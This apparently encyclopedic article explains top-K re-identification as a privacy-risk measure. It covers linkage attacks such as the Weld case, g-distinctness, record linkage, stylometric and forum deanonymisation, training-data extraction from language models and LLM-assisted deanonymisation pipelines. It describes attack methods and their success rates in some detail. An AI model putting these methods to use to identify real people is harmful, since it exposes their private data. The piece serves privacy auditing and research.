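# Top-K Re-identification as a Measure of How Many People a Language Model's Outputs Can Single Out

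## Linkage attacks, language models and the people in the training data

Top-K re-identification measures privacy risk when an attacker tries to match names to records that have none. It is the number of people for whom the attacker can draw up a list of K names that includes the right one, where K is a small number such as 5 or 10. When K is 1, it is the number of people the attacker names correctly on the first attempt.

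The measure comes from research on released data, such as hospital files with the names removed. Language models raise a similar worry because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, that contains details about living people. Anyone with access to a model can ask it questions. It would be useful to know how many people the answers could single out, but most audits so far have counted something else.

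### The governor's hospital record

A linkage attack matches records without names to a list of people with names, using details that appear in both. The standard example comes from Massachusetts in the 1990s. The Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees, held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical visit. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

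Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter registration list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex (Sweeney, 2002, *k-anonymity*). The insurance file had no names, but it included ZIP code, birth date and sex. William Weld, the governor, lived in Cambridge, and his records were in the file. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. A record in the insurance file with that combination therefore appeared to be the governor's, as did the diagnoses and prescriptions in it.

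Birth date, sex and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name a person but can help identify one when combined. Sweeney had estimated that the combination of these three is unique for most Americans. *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space* (Kroll, 2014) contrasts quasi-identifiers with direct identifiers, such as a social insurance number, which identify a person on their own. Removing direct identifiers is necessary for anonymity but, as the Weld case shows, not sufficient.

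The attacker also needs a register, a list of named people with their quasi-identifiers. In Weld's case, this was the voter roll. The candidate list is the set of people the attacker is still searching among, and for Weld it shrank from six to three to one. A record's data subject is the person it is about. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses the term for the person to whom personal data relates, and the University of Cambridge's *GDPR* glossary explains personal data as information relating to "an identified or identifiable living person".

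Weld was an unusually easy target, though. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, recounts that Weld collapsed at a college graduation on 18 May 1996. Local television replayed the footage, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had followed the news knew that a record existed and could have recognised it without a voter list. An attacker who picks a Cambridge resident at random has no such coverage to rely on and can't assume that a record exists, because the person may not work for the state or may not have been in hospital.

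Barth-Jones also objects that the voter list was incomplete. It held 54,805 people, in a city of about 99,000. Children explain some of the gap, but about 35 percent of adults were also missing, and one of the missing men might have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. To estimate the chance of this, Barth-Jones used the 2000 census, which counted 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62 percent. If there were only 150 such men, it is 66 percent. By this estimate, the voter list alone left roughly a one in three chance that the match was wrong.

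That is probably too harsh, because the calculation includes men on the voter list, and none of those men shared Weld's birthday. If 35 percent of the 173 were unlisted, like Cambridge adults in general, only about 60 men could have shared his birthday without appearing on the list, and the chance that none of them did is nearer 85 percent. A weaker objection still holds, which is that a register with gaps can make people look unique when they are not, and an attacker cannot detect the gaps from the register alone.

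Weld's age also made him easier to identify, because his ZIP code was full of students. Barth-Jones estimates that about a thousand 20-year-old men lived there, and only about 6 percent of them had a birth date that none of the others shared. A typical one shared his with two or three others, so even an attacker with a perfect register could only have narrowed the search to a few men. A measure whose only results are "identified" and "not identified" would count that student as safe.

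News stories can also identify people less famous than Weld. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney later took newspaper stories about hospital visits in Washington State and looked for the patients in the anonymised health records that the state shares or sells. The stories led to the matching record 43 percent of the time. Re-identification depends at least as much on what the attacker already knows about a person as on what is in the file.

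### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program, not a table with rows and fields. It takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

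Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" would come up about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Sampling is the usual method, so someone who asks the same question ten times may get several different answers. The number of times an attacker or an auditor may ask is called the query budget.

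The probability of a whole answer, often called its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. A model has only about a half-percent chance of generating a fifty-token passage in full, even if each token has a probability of 90 percent. So when a model gives a long, specific passage a high probability, the usual explanation is that the passage was in its training data.

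*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), such that the model assigns those sequences very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence. The common test splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it generates the second.

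Most researchers have run this test with greedy decoding, and it misses a good deal. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show one way that this happens. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding got 36 right. At the next position the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding took the wrong one, and the rest of the output drifted away from the passage. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing all 50 correctly. A user would need about six tries on average. (Practitioners call this method top-k sampling. It has no connection with the top-K rate.)

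Counting only exact copies also understates what a model can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta. Greedy decoding failed to reproduce it exactly, while sampling would do so about one time in seven. Including just two near copies raises the chance to more than one in three. Whether a near copy matters for privacy depends on the kind of information, since a biography with two words changed still describes the same person but a phone number with one digit changed belongs to somebody else.

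### Memorisation and association

A model can reproduce a passage about someone and still be no use to a stranger looking for that person. In the tests above, the tester prompts the model with the exact words that came before the passage in the training data, which a stranger seldom has. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, define a model as having memorised a personal detail if some sequence from its training data can prompt it to produce that detail. They define it as able to associate the detail with its owner if an attacker without access to the training data can write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that elicits it.

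They measured both on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included the emails of the Enron Corporation. From those emails they collected 3,238 pairs of a name and an email address, leaving out Enron's own addresses because anyone who knows their pattern of first name, dot, last name can work them out. Given the 200 tokens before an address, the largest model produced the correct address in 285 cases, or 8.8 percent. When asked in plain words for a named person's email address, it got one right. The best prompt built on a name alone imitated the header of a forwarded email and recovered 40 addresses, or 1.24 percent. Huang and colleagues concede that this prompt does not strictly fit their own definition, because they took the format from the training data.

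The 40 correct addresses include some guesses. On a matching set of addresses that did not appear in the training data, the same prompt was right 0.19 percent of the time, which would be about six in 3,238. Guessing has a much larger effect when the attacker knows the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Given five example addresses from the same domain, the largest model was right 37 percent of the time, but a simple rule that fills in common name patterns was right 47 percent of the time.

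Huang and colleagues conclude that the risk to a specific person is low, partly for a reason that doesn't depend on experiments. An attacker doesn't have the text preceding the person's address if the training data is private, and if the data is public, an attacker who has found that text has also found the address. The remaining risk is that the model produces the address by accident.

Later work mostly supports the gap between the two abilities. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) covers larger models and reports strong association on a dataset of commonsense knowledge but much weaker results on emails. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in 32 languages. Their largest model completed about 1.1 percent of email addresses from the preceding text and about 0.06 percent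 from prompts built on a person's name. They also checked how much of each address was already visible in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90 percent for the addresses that the model got right from the preceding text and 50 percent for the rest, so most of the apparent leaks were completions of something the tester had typed in.

Larger models could exceed these rates. The largest model that Huang and colleagues tested has 2.7 billion parameters and the largest that Luo and colleagues tested has 13 billion, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, looked at 200 individuals across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that memorisation of facts about them rose with model size and with the person's presence on the web.

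### Counting people and counting strings

Suppose a developer has trained a model on text about a million people, and a stranger who has never seen that text can question the model. How many of the million could the stranger identify with the help of its answers, either exactly or as one of a handful of candidates?

Take one of the million, an invented vet who gave evidence at a planning inquiry in a small town. The stranger has heard about the evidence and wants the name. In twenty tries the model gives the name of a local councillor eleven times, the vet's name six times and a third name three times. An audit that looks only at the most frequent answer records a failure. With K set to 3 the vet counts, and the stranger could probably finish the job with a phone call. (The vet should count against the model only if the name came up because of the training data, and a short list of local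 worthies might well contain it anyway.)

Published figures usually don't measure how many people a model's outputs can single out. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the text before each one, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, and just under 20 percent of the email addresses. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses. Multiplying that by the email rate gives a very rough estimate of 2.5 million reproducible addresses, which is not the same as 2.5 million people.

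Counting the addresses and phone numbers a model outputs does not show how many people it can single out. One person may have four addresses, and the same address may occur on hundreds of pages. A shop's enquiries line belongs to nobody in particular, and an IP address may point to a machine in a data centre. Some strings do belong to one person but appear without a name. Luo and colleagues treat this as a separate form of memorisation, in which the tester asks for something like a list of phone numbers without naming anyone.

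Counting leaked identifiers can also understate the risk. A model that never produces an email address or a phone number may still connect a named woman with her employer, her home town and a court case. Staufer describes personal data in a model as links between a person, a property and a value, such as a name, "occupation" and "vet", and notes that most audits measure how often a model leaks a type of data and seldom what it holds about a given individual. The number of leaked strings also doesn't show how many people they concern, since ten thousand strings might concern ten thousand people or three hundred whose details appear all over the web.

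## Counting people who can be narrowed down to K candidates

Governor Weld was the only man on the Cambridge voter list with his birth date and ZIP code. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used the 1990 census to estimate that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87 percent, had a combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code that nobody else shared. The share fell to 53 percent with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18 percent with the county.

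The 87 percent is probably too high because of how Sweeney counted. Her census tables gave the number of residents in each ZIP code by age band, not by birth date. For each band, she calculated the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The band from 19 to 24 covers six years, so it has 365 × 2 × 6, or 4,380, combinations. She counted all of a ZIP code's residents in a band as likely to be unique if there were no more residents than combinations, and none of them otherwise.

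The New York ZIP code that contains the state university at Stony Brook shows how rough this rule is. It had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so the rule counted none of them. With 300 fewer, it would have counted them all. In either case, if birth dates fall evenly, only a little over a third would actually be unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, replaced the all-or-nothing rule with an estimate of how many people share each birth date. This gave 63 percent for the 2000 census and 61 percent for 1990. Without a detailed account of Sweeney's method, Golle could only guess why the results differed, and suggested that the 1990 tables were too coarse at the ZIP code level. The all-or-nothing rule probably explains a good part of the difference.

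A count of unique people leaves out those who are not unique but may still be narrowed down to a few candidates. When Golle used the county instead of the ZIP code, 14.8 percent of the population were unique, but 43.6 percent were in a group of five or fewer people with the same county, sex and birth date. The second figure was 63 percent among people over 60.

### Groups of two, three and more

*Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) gives a measure that counts people in small groups as well as unique people. It calls a person g-distinct if at most g−1 other people in the population have the same quasi-identifiers. A unique person is 1-distinct. Someone who shares a combination with four others is 5-distinct, and so is everyone in a smaller group.

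Census tables contain no birth dates, so Benitez and Malin estimate the group sizes with a formula from Golle. Suppose that n people fall at random into b equally likely bins, such as the days of the year. The expected number of bins that hold exactly i people is

f(i) = C(n, i) × b^(1−n) × (b−1)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. The reasoning behind it is short. A particular set of i people lands in a particular bin, with everyone else outside it, with probability (1/b)^i × ((b−1)/b)^(n−i). Multiplying by the number of possible sets and by the number of bins gives the formula. Since a bin with i people in it accounts for i people, the expected number of g-distinct people is

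h(g) = 1 × f(1) + 2 × f(2) + … + g × f(g)

Their example is a group of 200 men in one county, all 24 years old and of the same race. Only the birthday is left to tell them apart, so n is 200 and b is 365. The formula gives these expected numbers:

| Men sharing a birthday | Birthdays of this kind | Men concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.9 | 115.9 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
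| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

About 116 of the men are unique, and 199.95 of them are 5-distinct.

Now suppose an attacker has the names and birthdays of all 200 men, along with their 200 medical records, which carry birthdays but no names. If only one man has a given birthday, the match is certain. If three men share a birthday, pairing their names and records at random produces one correct match on average, and the same is true for a group of any size. The expected number of correct matches therefore equals the number of distinct birthdays among the men, which is on average 365 × (1 − (364/365)^200), or about 154. Benitez and Malin call this number the total risk.

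So the attacker gets 154 names right. The number of unique men underestimates this by 38 because it leaves out lucky guesses in the shared groups, and the number of 5-distinct men overestimates it by 46 because it includes every man the attacker would misname.

The error can be far larger than this. If the 200 men fell into 40 groups of exactly five, all 200 would be 5-distinct and none unique, and the attacker would get 40 right. The 5-distinct count would barely change, but the number of correct matches would fall by almost three quarters. A 5-distinct count guarantees only that a random guess about each of those people has at least a one in five chance of being right.

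Reporting unique people separately is still useful because the attacker knows that those 116 matches are right but can't tell which of the other 84 are. An attacker who wants one particular person's record gains more from a certain match than from one with a 50% chance of being right.

Weld's case has the same arithmetic. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, keep the chance that a person is unique apart from the chance that a match is correct. With a statistical model of the Massachusetts population, they put the first at 58 percent for Weld and the second at 77 percent. Those are also the shares in the example, 116 and 154 out of 200. It isn't a coincidence, since both calculations spread people at random over possible combinations, and in that case a 58 percent chance of being unique always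 goes with a 77 percent chance of a correct match. (The model takes no account of the voter list, which had already ruled out the other registered men.)

### Ohio with and without the voter roll

Benitez and Malin applied these measures to every US state under two sets of rules for sharing health records, both from HIPAA, the main federal law on health data privacy. The Limited Dataset rules let researchers who sign an agreement receive records with the county and full date of birth. Of the details Benitez and Malin consider, the Safe Harbor rules, which cover data that anyone may use, leave only the year of birth, sex, race and state.

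They also considered two attackers. One has a register of the whole population with every detail that the rules leave in the records. The other has only what is in the state's real voter roll. The researchers asked each state's election office in 2008 what its roll contained.

In Ohio, 18.7 percent of the population is unique to a full-knowledge attacker using a Limited Dataset, and 59.7 percent is 5-distinct. More than 99.9 percent is 31-distinct, so the attacker could narrow almost anyone in the state down to a list of 31 names. Under Safe Harbor, 0.0003 percent is unique and 0.002 percent is 5-distinct.

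Ohio's voter roll, however, gave only the county and year of birth. An attacker who relies on it can't use the day and month of birth, sex or race in the medical records, because the roll has nothing to compare them with. The unique share drops from 18.7 to 0.002 percent, and the 5-distinct share from 59.7 to 0.01 percent. In a state of about 11 million people, the number of unique people falls from some two million to a couple of hundred. Even the 3,500-distinct share is only a little over half the population.

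The low figures hold only for an attacker limited to the voter roll. One who found exact birth dates elsewhere would get close to the high figures. In Texas, the voter roll contained every detail in a Limited Dataset, so an attacker with the roll could narrow down as many people as one with full knowledge. Across all the states, the median share of 10-distinct people was 92.5 percent with full knowledge and 36 percent with the voter roll. The voter-roll share ranged from zero in some states to 99 percent in others.

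The choice of g can also change which states look worst, so an attacker who needs certainty would pick different states from one who accepts ten candidates. When Benitez and Malin considered linking a Limited Dataset to the voter roll, Kentucky had the second-highest share of unique people but the ninth-highest share of 10-distinct people.

All of these results tend to overstate the risk, because Benitez and Malin assume that the register lists everyone in the released data. The Cambridge voter list left out many of those people. Benitez and Malin also assume that birthdays are spread evenly over the year, as Golle does, and use a census that was already several years old.

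### Ranking candidates when nothing matches exactly

Records can be sorted into groups only if they match exactly or not at all. Statistical agencies often prevent exact matches by altering the records they publish, for example by adding random noise to incomes or swapping values between similar people. An attacker who knows somebody's real income then has to look for the closest record. The US Census Bureau's *Re-identification Methods for Masked Microdata* (2004) describes this kind of matching, and the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025) still includes record linkage among its risk measures.

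*Revisiting Distance-Based Record Linkage for Privacy-Preserving Release of Statistical Datasets* (Herranz, Nin and colleagues, 2015) defines the usual form, distance-based record linkage. For each person in the original file, the attacker measures the distance from the person's true values to every altered record, and succeeds if the person's own record is the nearest. If several records tie for nearest and the person's own is one of them, the person counts as one divided by the number of tied records. The disclosure risk is the average over everyone, which is a top-1 rate.

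Calculating a top-K rate also requires counting, for each person, the altered records that are closer to that person than their own altered record is. A person would be on a list of K candidates if this count is below K. Herranz and colleagues define the same count, but only to speed up another calculation.

Their small example shows how many people the top-1 rate can leave out. Four people have two numbers each, which place them at the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The agency's alterations move the first person's record to (0, 0) and the others outwards to (0, 2.1), (−2.1, 0) and (0, −2.1). The record at (0, 0) is now the nearest one for all four people, so only one of the four matches is right and the top-1 rate is 25 percent. For each of the other three people, their own record is the second nearest, so the top-2 rate is 100 percent.

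An attacker could also use the fact that no two people share a record. The attacker would match all four correctly by choosing the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance. But Herranz and colleagues give another four-person example in which this method lowers the number of correct matches from one to none. They recommend that agencies report both measures.

Their attacker knows the true values for everyone in the file. They justify this assumption as the standard worst case, since an attacker who knows less would usually do worse.

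Other evidence, such as writing style, has no fields to compare. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to identify bloggers by their style. They took three random posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank 100,000 blogs by how likely each was to be the source. The program ignored the topic and turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals.

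The right blog came first in 20 percent of cases and was among the first 20 in 35 percent. The chance rate is K divided by the number of candidates, so a random ordering would put the right blog among the first 20 once in 5,000 tries. Narayanan explains in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that the reason for reporting the longer list is that an investigator would go on to check it by other means.

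The test is easier than many real cases because the anonymous posts come from the same blog that the program must find. Narayanan and colleagues also found about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, using Google profiles that listed both. When the program had to find one blog in a pair from the other, the top-1 rate fell to about 12 percent.

The program could also decline to guess when it was unsure. With this option, precision, the share of its guesses that were right, rose from 20 to over 80 percent. Recall, the share of all authors it identified, fell by half, to about 10 percent. The program therefore identified about 10,000 of the 100,000 authors, and an attacker would know that most of its guesses were right.

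### Top-K re-identification on health forums

*De-Health* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2019) measures whether an attacker can narrow an anonymous user down to a list of at most K candidates. It uses posts from two American health forums, WebMD and HealthBoards, where patients discuss their illnesses under usernames. The attacker has posts with the usernames removed and a second set of posts whose accounts are known. An anonymous user who has a true match in the second set is top-K re-identifiable if some method can, with probability approaching 1, find a set of at most K known users that contains the match.

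In Ji and colleagues' method, the K candidates are the known users most similar to the anonymous one. Similarity combines writing habits, which have by far the largest weight, with how much a user joins in discussions and with whom. They tested the method by splitting each user's posts into a known part and an anonymous part, which makes it a closed-world test, where every target has a true match among the known users.

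When Ji and colleagues treated 70 percent of the posts as known and the rest as anonymous, the true match was among the 500 most similar users for 96 percent of the 89,393 people on WebMD and 64.7 percent of the 388,398 on HealthBoards. Chance alone would give 0.6 percent and 0.1 percent. On WebMD, the top-500 rate rose with the share of posts that were anonymous, from 43.5 percent when a tenth were to 100 percent when half were.

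Real attackers usually face an open world, in which some targets have no match. Ji and colleagues simulated this with two sets of users that overlapped only partly. On WebMD, the top-500 rate was 74.2 percent when the overlap was 90 percent and 58.4 percent when it was 70 percent.

They also proved that the chance of the list missing the true match is at most 2(N − K) × exp(−d²/4δ²), where N is the number of known users, d is the difference between the average distance to a true match and the average distance to a wrong one, and δ measures how widely those distances vary. This limit depends mostly on the exponential, so the guarantee is strong when true matches look very different from wrong ones, and the length of the list has little effect. On WebMD, going from one candidate to 500 lowers the limit by only about half a percent of its value, whereas the measured success rates rise with K.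 The formula is therefore little help in choosing K, and only a test can show how much a longer list adds.

A list of 500 is too long to check by hand. Ji and colleagues use a second program to pick one user from the list or decide that there is no match. The candidates are forum accounts, so finding the right one does not by itself reveal the person's name. In a separate attack that linked accounts to other websites, Ji and colleagues connected 347 of 2,805 WebMD users to real people.

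### How the two counts fit together

When an attacker ranks candidates for a target, everyone with the same quasi-identifiers as the target ties for first place. Suppose g people, including the target, are tied, and the attacker keeps K names and breaks ties at random. The target is then always on the list if g is at most K, and is on it with probability K/g if g is larger.

For K = 1 that probability is 1/g, and its sum over the 200 men is again 154. A top-1 rate with random tie-breaking is therefore the total risk of Benitez and Malin, not the share of unique people. For K = 2, 179 of the men are 2-distinct, but about 192 would appear on a list of two names, since a man who shares his birthday with two others still has a two-in-three chance of being listed. The number of K-distinct people is always a lower limit on the number who appear on a list of K.

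The difference disappears when groups are very large. Nearly half of Ohio's population is in a voter-roll group of more than 3,500 people. Someone in such a group has less than a 1 in 700 chance of being on a list of five.

With exact matching against a complete register, the true person is certain to be in the group, and the attacker can see how big the group is. So if 35 percent of a population is 20-distinct, the attacker knows which 35 percent. A ranked list always has K names, whether or not one of them is right. The blog experiment had a top-20 rate of 35 percent, but the attacker could not tell which lists contained the author unless the program also estimated its own confidence.

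### Lists of K and k-anonymity

The best-known way to protect released records is to enlarge the groups of people whose records look the same. In the paper that tells the Weld story, Sweeney defines a release as k-anonymous if each person's information is indistinguishable from that of at least k−1 other people in the release. A companion paper, Sweeney (2002), describes how to achieve this by generalisation, which replaces a value with a less specific one, and suppression, which leaves it out. Golle estimates that 63.3 percent of Americans are unique by sex, ZIP code and full date of birth. Generalising the date to month and year lowers this to 4.2 percent, and generalising it to the year alone lowers it to 0.2 percent.

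The k in k-anonymity counts people in the release, while the g in g-distinct counts people in the population. Golle, however, uses "k-anonymous" for groups in the population. Everyone in the release is also in the population, so a person's group in the population is at least as large as their group in the release. If a release is 5-anonymous, nobody in it is 4-distinct, and a single guess at any person's identity is right at most 20 percent of the time.

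A file can satisfy 5-anonymity and still have a top-5 rate of 100 percent. If every group has exactly five people in both the file and the population, the right name is on every list of five. Five is also a common threshold among health and statistical agencies, according to Benitez and Malin, so a top-5 count may include the same people whom an agency considers protected. Whether they should count as exposed depends on what an attacker can do with five names.

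Altered records and writing samples need a ranked measure because they usually have no groups to count. Herranz and colleagues note that agencies reserve distance-based linkage for data they have protected by noise or swapping, since group size already serves as the test for k-anonymous files. Among the 100,000 blogs, for example, no two have the same text, so k would be 1 for every author, yet the program's first guess was right for only one author in five.

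## What an attacker gains from a shortlist of K people

A shortlist of five names is much more useful to an attacker who can check them. In one Canadian case, the attacker was a national broadcaster, which used an access-to-information request to get the government's database of adverse drug reactions. The database contains no names, but the broadcaster found a report on a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a particular drug. It compared the report with published obituaries, contacted her family and broadcast a story that used her death as an example.

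El Emam, Dankar and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, built a model of risk on this case. In their invented example, a report concerns a 44-year-old man who died in Ontario on 23 October 2006, and four obituaries fit. An attacker who picks one at random is right one time in four and never finds out. A journalist can ring the first family and, if the answer is no, go on to the next. Some families won't answer and others may not tell the truth, so the model includes p, the chance that a check settles whether a name is right. If F names fit the record and the attacker checks M of them, the chance of ending up with a confirmed name is

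M × p / F

as long as at least two names remain unchecked. With fewer left, the attacker can also work by elimination. If p is 0.9, the journalist has a 22.5 percent chance of a confirmed name after one call, 45 percent after two, 86 percent after three and 97 percent after four.

The best argument for reporting a top-K rate is that, if K is the number of names an attacker is willing to check and a check usually shows whether a name is right, the attacker will end up naming roughly the people in the top-K count. The top-1 rate would leave most of them out.

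K then depends on the attacker's motive. El Emam and colleagues found one extortion case in which a patient's health information was valued at $1.20, which would pay for at most a few minutes' work, so they assume that an attacker who wants money makes one check. For journalists, and for researchers trying to show that a release is unsafe, they suggest 10 or 15 checks, based on real attacks.

In Sweeney's study of Washington State hospital records, 35 of 81 newspaper stories matched a single record. An earlier account, *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), reports that ten more stories matched two records, eleven matched three or more and 25 matched none. A shortlist of two therefore covers 56 percent of the stories, compared with 43 percent for a single match. For each of those ten patients, one more detail might show which of the two records is theirs.

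### Language models as the second check

Phone calls are slow, and few attackers would make hundreds of them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check candidates instead. First, a model summarises what a person's posts reveal about them, and software ranks the candidates by how similar their summaries are. A model then reads the top-ranked summaries and picks one. Finally, each pick is scored for plausibility so that the attacker can drop the doubtful ones. De-Health also narrowed the list of candidates before choosing, but with simpler programs.

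In one test, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year. They then tried to match each earlier part to its later part among 10,000 candidates. The correct match ranked first for about 60 percent of users and in the top 15 for about 80 percent. A random ranking would put it in the top 15 for 0.15 percent of users.

The second model received only those 15 candidates, so it could not identify the remaining fifth of users. The top-15 rate therefore sets a ceiling for every later stage, which a top-1 rate cannot do. The full method came fairly close to that ceiling. When the attacker kept only the most plausible picks, so that 90 percent of them were right, recall was 67 percent, compared with 38 percent for ranking alone. Most of the improvement came from the last stage, which an attacker interested in a single person can't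 use because it compares picks for different users.

In a second test, researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked to their LinkedIn pages from the forum, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. At 99 percent precision, ranking alone found 4.4 percent of them, and this rose to 45.1 percent when models read the top 100 candidates for each person.

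The shortlist does not account for all of that tenfold gain. The ranking's confidence was measured crudely, by the gap in similarity between the first and second candidates, so reaching 99 percent precision meant discarding most of its correct guesses. At 90 percent precision the gain is about twofold, from 26.3 to 54.2 percent. A separate run on the full pool of candidates also gave 33.0 percent at 99 percent precision instead of 45.1. People who publish a link between their accounts probably reveal more about themselves than people who are trying to hide.

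Even so, checking candidates has become cheap. Lermen and colleagues also tested a model that searched the web by itself, for $1 to $4 per person. It identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, and 90 percent of its guesses were correct.

Wen and Li (2026) found in *AgentDoxx* that searching for candidates is now the harder part of identifying someone. They wrote 822 invented interviews around public facts about real people and asked models to name the person behind each one. Once the right name appeared in the search results, the models gave it in 91.2 percent of cases. But even the best configuration brought up the right name for only 53.3 percent of the interviews. This is another reason to measure the shortlist separately. However, people who are easy to find are probably also easy to confirm, so the 91.2 percent might not hold for the rest if a better search found them.

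A second check also needs evidence that the ranking has not already used. Two Reddit accounts with similar summaries may still differ in a detail that identifies the right one. But if five people share the same birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the attacker has only those three fields, no amount of reasoning will tell them apart.

### A list with no measure of confidence

A top-K rate never falls as K rises, and it reaches 100 percent when K equals the number of candidates. A high rate therefore means little unless K and the chance rate are also reported.

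As with the ranked blogs, the attacker also can't tell which lists to trust. Lermen and colleagues took 5,000 Reddit users who had a true match among the candidates and 5,000 who had none, and sorted all of them by the similarity of their best candidate. This separated the two groups barely better than a random order would, even though ranking candidates by similarity put four in five true matches in the top 15.

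An attacker can get the missing confidence from other evidence. Wen and Li had each model give a confidence label to each of its guesses. For the six strongest configurations with web search, keeping only the guesses labeled "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent.

The accuracy of the confidence labels varies with the model and its access to web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 97 percent of its "very high" guesses but only 44 percent of its "high" ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99 percent of its "very high" guesses when it could search the web and in 55 percent when it could not. An attacker would have to test a model on people whose identities are known before relying on its labels. The interviews covered only people with public web pages, so precision may be lower for people without them.

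### Larger pools

Most tests use far fewer candidates than a real attacker would face. Lermen and colleagues repeated the Hacker News search with pools of different sizes and measured recall at 90 percent precision:

| Candidates | Ranking alone | With models reading the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

The full method's recall fell only 13 points when the candidate pool grew 89 times larger. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, with recall falling about nine points for every tenfold increase in candidates, and projected 45 percent among a million people and 27 percent among 100 million.

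Such lines can give very inaccurate predictions. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, studied how the top-1 rate falls as the population grows. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99 percent of people in a group of 100 and 80 percent in a group of 1,000. With population on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those two points predicts 61 percent for 10,000 people, while their formula predicts about 21 percent.

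A simplified case shows why the drop can be so sudden. Suppose people fall at random into 2,150 equally common types, and the attacker can tell the types apart but not the people within a type. Small groups contain few people of the same type, so nearly everyone stands out. Once there are more people than types, nearly everyone has a double. The same calculation as for the 200 men and their birthdays gives these results:

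| People | Top-1 rate | Top-5 rate | Share who are 5-distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 85% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 11% | 0% |

As the number of candidates grows, the top-5 rate stays high for longer than the top-1 rate, then falls in the same way. A researcher who tested this method on 1,000 people would report that the attacker can always narrow the search to five, but an attacker with 100,000 candidates could do so for only one person in nine. Rocher and colleagues also give a formula for the share of people in small groups when some types are much more common than others, as is usual.

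Real methods lose accuracy at different rates as the group grows. The formula of Rocher and colleagues predicts that recognising authors by their writing style gets much harder above 100 to 1,000 people, while one face recognition system would still pick out 62 percent of people from a single photograph among everyone on Earth. When Rocher and colleagues fitted the formula to groups a tenth of the final size, its predictions missed the true rate by about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for methods such as face recognition. The simpler curves they tried missed by 15 points or more for both.

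None of this refutes the straight line in the Hacker News test. Lermen and colleagues measured recall at a fixed precision, not the top-1 rate, and their results lie close to a line up to 89,000 candidates. A projection to a million candidates goes about eleven times beyond the data and may be roughly right, but the projection to 100 million goes about a thousand times beyond it and deserves little weight.

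### Targets who are not among the candidates

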